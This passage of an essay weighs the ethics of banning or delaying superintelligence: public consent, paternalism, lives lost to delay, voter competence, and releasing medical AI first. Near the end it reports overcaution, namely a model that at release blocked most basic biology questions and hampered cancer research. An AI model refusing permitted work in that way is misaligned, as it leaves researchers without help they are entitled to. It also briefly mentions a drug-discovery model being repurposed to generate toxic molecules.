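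A permanent ban is the hardest restriction to justify to willing users, because it would bind them even if every adult in the world agreed with them. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sees arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but thinks the permanent ban goes too far. The consent argument supports his view, because it would restrict superintelligence only until people agreed to it. Supporters of a permanent ban could appeal to Mill's exception for slavery, since people who created something that ruled them forever would be giving up every later choice. But that exception would cover only a superintelligence beyond human control, which most supporters of superintelligence don't want either.

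### Speaking for the public without its authority

Most signatories of the 2025 Statement aren't accountable to voters, so the objection that nobody elected Dario Amodei applies to them too. An elected congressman, Don Beyer, did sign, and the organisers polled Americans before releasing the Statement, but a poll doesn't authorise anyone to speak for the public.

According to its preamble, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the Statement aims only to show how many "experts and public figures" oppose a rush to superintelligence, so people who sign it are speaking for themselves. The complaint is fairer when campaigners claim more, as Max Tegmark did when he treated 5% support for the fastest development as 95% opposition to a race.

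Campaigners also have less power than the companies. They need a legislature to enact a prohibition, and voters can remove the legislators, whereas a company can begin a training run without a public vote. Speaking for others without their authority is presumptuous, but it is paternalistic only if the speaker wants to protect people from their own choice. One test is whether a campaigner would accept an informed public vote to go ahead. If she would keep the prohibition anyway, for the voters' own good, she is being paternalistic.

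### The people who would die waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since illness and age will kill everyone now alive. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. People who favour speed call the patients whom a faster cure would have saved an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can identify them. Those patients would not have agreed to a delay, just as the public has not agreed to the risk.

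The number of deaths a delay would cause depends on what superintelligence could do. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or 62 million a year. Cancer kills almost 10 million of them. Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay that powerful AI might cut cancer mortality by 95%. The table shows how many deaths a one-year delay would cause under three assumptions. It also shows how much the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save as many lives, given a world population of eight billion.

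| What superintelligence would achieve | Deaths from a year's delay | Reduction in risk that would save as many lives |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death immediately | 62 million | 0.78 percentage points |
| Prevent 95% of cancer deaths immediately | 9.5 million | 0.12 points |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of success and reaching only half of patients | 2.4 million | 0.03 points |

Suppose safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 5% over ten years, an average of half a percentage point a year. Each year of delay would then save 40 million lives on average. That is fewer lives than the delay would lose under the first assumption, but over four times as many as it would lose under the second. The comparison counts deaths, not years of life, and leaves out future generations.

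In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues that medicine is short of data and experiments, not intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet approvals of new treatments have stayed flat. Her evidence shows that more knowledge doesn't automatically produce more cures. But growth in research is a poor proxy for superhuman intelligence, which might design much better experiments. Clinical trials would still take time, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients live longer.

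In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky argues that delay sacrifices no lives, because a rushed superintelligence would kill the sick along with everyone else. That follows if catastrophe is nearly certain, as he believes. But if the risk is 10%, a dying patient has a 90% chance of surviving the launch and perhaps no chance of surviving without it.

He also points out that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, an objection that holds whatever the odds. Some of them would refuse. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, the AI researcher Emma Pierson explains that she carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40. Surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before she wrote it, when she was 35. She still hopes for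 slower progress, partly because she doubts that AI will cure cancer soon and partly because she thinks institutions aren't ready for AI's other effects. Neither Pierson nor the executives who cite patients as a reason to hurry can speak for patients in general.

Getting superintelligence sooner would help the poor only if its benefits reached them. Nearly five million children die each year before they turn five, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, which doctors can already treat. Faster economic growth might pay for the clinics such children lack, but new cures could fail to reach them, as existing treatments often do.

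### Withholding help and imposing danger

The complaint about delay assumes that keeping a cure from someone is as bad as putting her in danger. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave a reason to doubt this. In her example, rescuers driving to save five people from drowning find a man trapped on the road. They may not run him over, even though the five will drown if they stop. Most people conclude that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. A developer who stopped work because it endangered others would be like the rescuers who stopped.

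A legal ban on superintelligence resembles blocking an ambulance. Someone who blocks an ambulance on a clear road shares responsibility for the patient's death, and can't excuse himself by saying that he only failed to help. But he would be right to block it if the driver was about to run someone over. Whether a ban wrongs the sick therefore depends on whether developers were entitled to endanger other people. If superintelligence endangered them no more than an ambulance endangers pedestrians, a ban would be very hard to justify to someone who was dying.

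American drug law limits the risks patients may choose to take. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs that regulators haven't approved. Congress relaxed the rules in 2018 for some drugs that have passed an early trial. Those patients had a much stronger case than a patient who wants superintelligence launched early, because they wanted to risk only their own lives and an early launch would risk everyone's.

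Someone who dies because superintelligence was delayed loses as much as someone who dies in an accident. But withholding help is different from imposing danger, so these deaths don't automatically rule out a delay. A government that imposed one would still have to justify its length and do what it could to save patients by other means.

### Deciding for voters who know too little

Some critics of public consent say that voters don't understand superintelligence well enough to decide about it. Critics who conclude that somebody wiser should decide for the voters' own good are themselves being paternalistic. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, describes paternalists as supposing that they can make the wiser decisions. *Internal and External Paternalism* adopts a definition that includes interfering with a person's decision-making with indifference to his values or preferences. An executive who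 built superintelligence without asking, because he was sure people would thank him later, would come close to meeting that definition. An executive who did so only for the money would not be a paternalist, but the public would have at least as much reason to complain.

Part of the defence of expertise comes from Mill, who proposed in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that educated people should get extra votes. This was consistent with *On Liberty* because a voter exercises power over others. A foolish vote on superintelligence could kill a neighbour or deny her a cure, so limiting voters' power for her sake doesn't treat them as children. The proposal still has to answer Estlund's objection that people could reasonably suspect any test of wisdom is biased.

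Experts show voters more respect when they correct factual mistakes and leave the voters' values alone. The encyclopedia calls this weak paternalism, and gives the example of making people wear seatbelts if they really do prefer safety to convenience. Suppose voters decided to accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe, and approved a project because they believed its risk was 0.1%. If experts then showed that the risk was 5%, officials who stopped the project would be applying the voters' standard. If they let it continue because they thought the cures were worth the risk, they would be replacing that standard with their own.

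People can also choose to let experts decide, as parliaments do when they allow central banks to set interest rates. Such delegation is compatible with a consent requirement as long as voters can take the power back. No electorate has given AI companies this power over superintelligence, and nobody could take it back after a launch that went wrong.

Mill's bridge example is a good guide if the only problem is that voters are uninformed. A bystander holds a man back from a damaged bridge, tells him about the damage, and then respects his choice. Similarly, a government could delay superintelligence while people learned about it, but it would have to accept their decision even if they chose to go ahead.

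### Medical AI first

One compromise would be to release narrow medical AI as quickly as possible while delaying superintelligence. Javorsky describes software that finds breast cancer in mammograms, predicts whether a new drug will be toxic, and helps surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Small companies and universities build such tools from carefully chosen data. The Statement's preamble also welcomes AI tools that could improve health. Yudkowsky wants faster work on narrow AI, gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and recommends preserving the brains of people who die before a cure arrives. Nobody has revived anyone preserved this way, so dying patients may not take that offer seriously.

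Critics can object that the most useful medical AI may not be narrow. A reader commenting on *The costs of caution* argues that slowing language models needn't delay medicine, but concedes that such a model might be able to automate medical research. Pierson's doctoral students already describe their analyses of medical data in plain English and have AI carry them out. A system that could read the literature, plan experiments and write its own software would help with cancer, but it might also be able to speed up AI research, in which case a rule like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid it. Regulators could instead license hospitals and laboratories to use existing general models while forbidding more capable ones. This would preserve today's benefits but give up any that the more capable models could add.

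Narrow tools can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers reversed a drug-discovery model's goal so that it searched for toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. But precautions against such misuse can hinder medical research. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it initially blocked most basic biology questions for fear of bioweapons, which Pierson says made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors.

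Under this compromise, a legislature that delayed superintelligence would also have to pay for more cancer research itself, because investors who could no longer fund superintelligence wouldn't necessarily fund cancer research instead. Javorsky puts spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026, about 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute.
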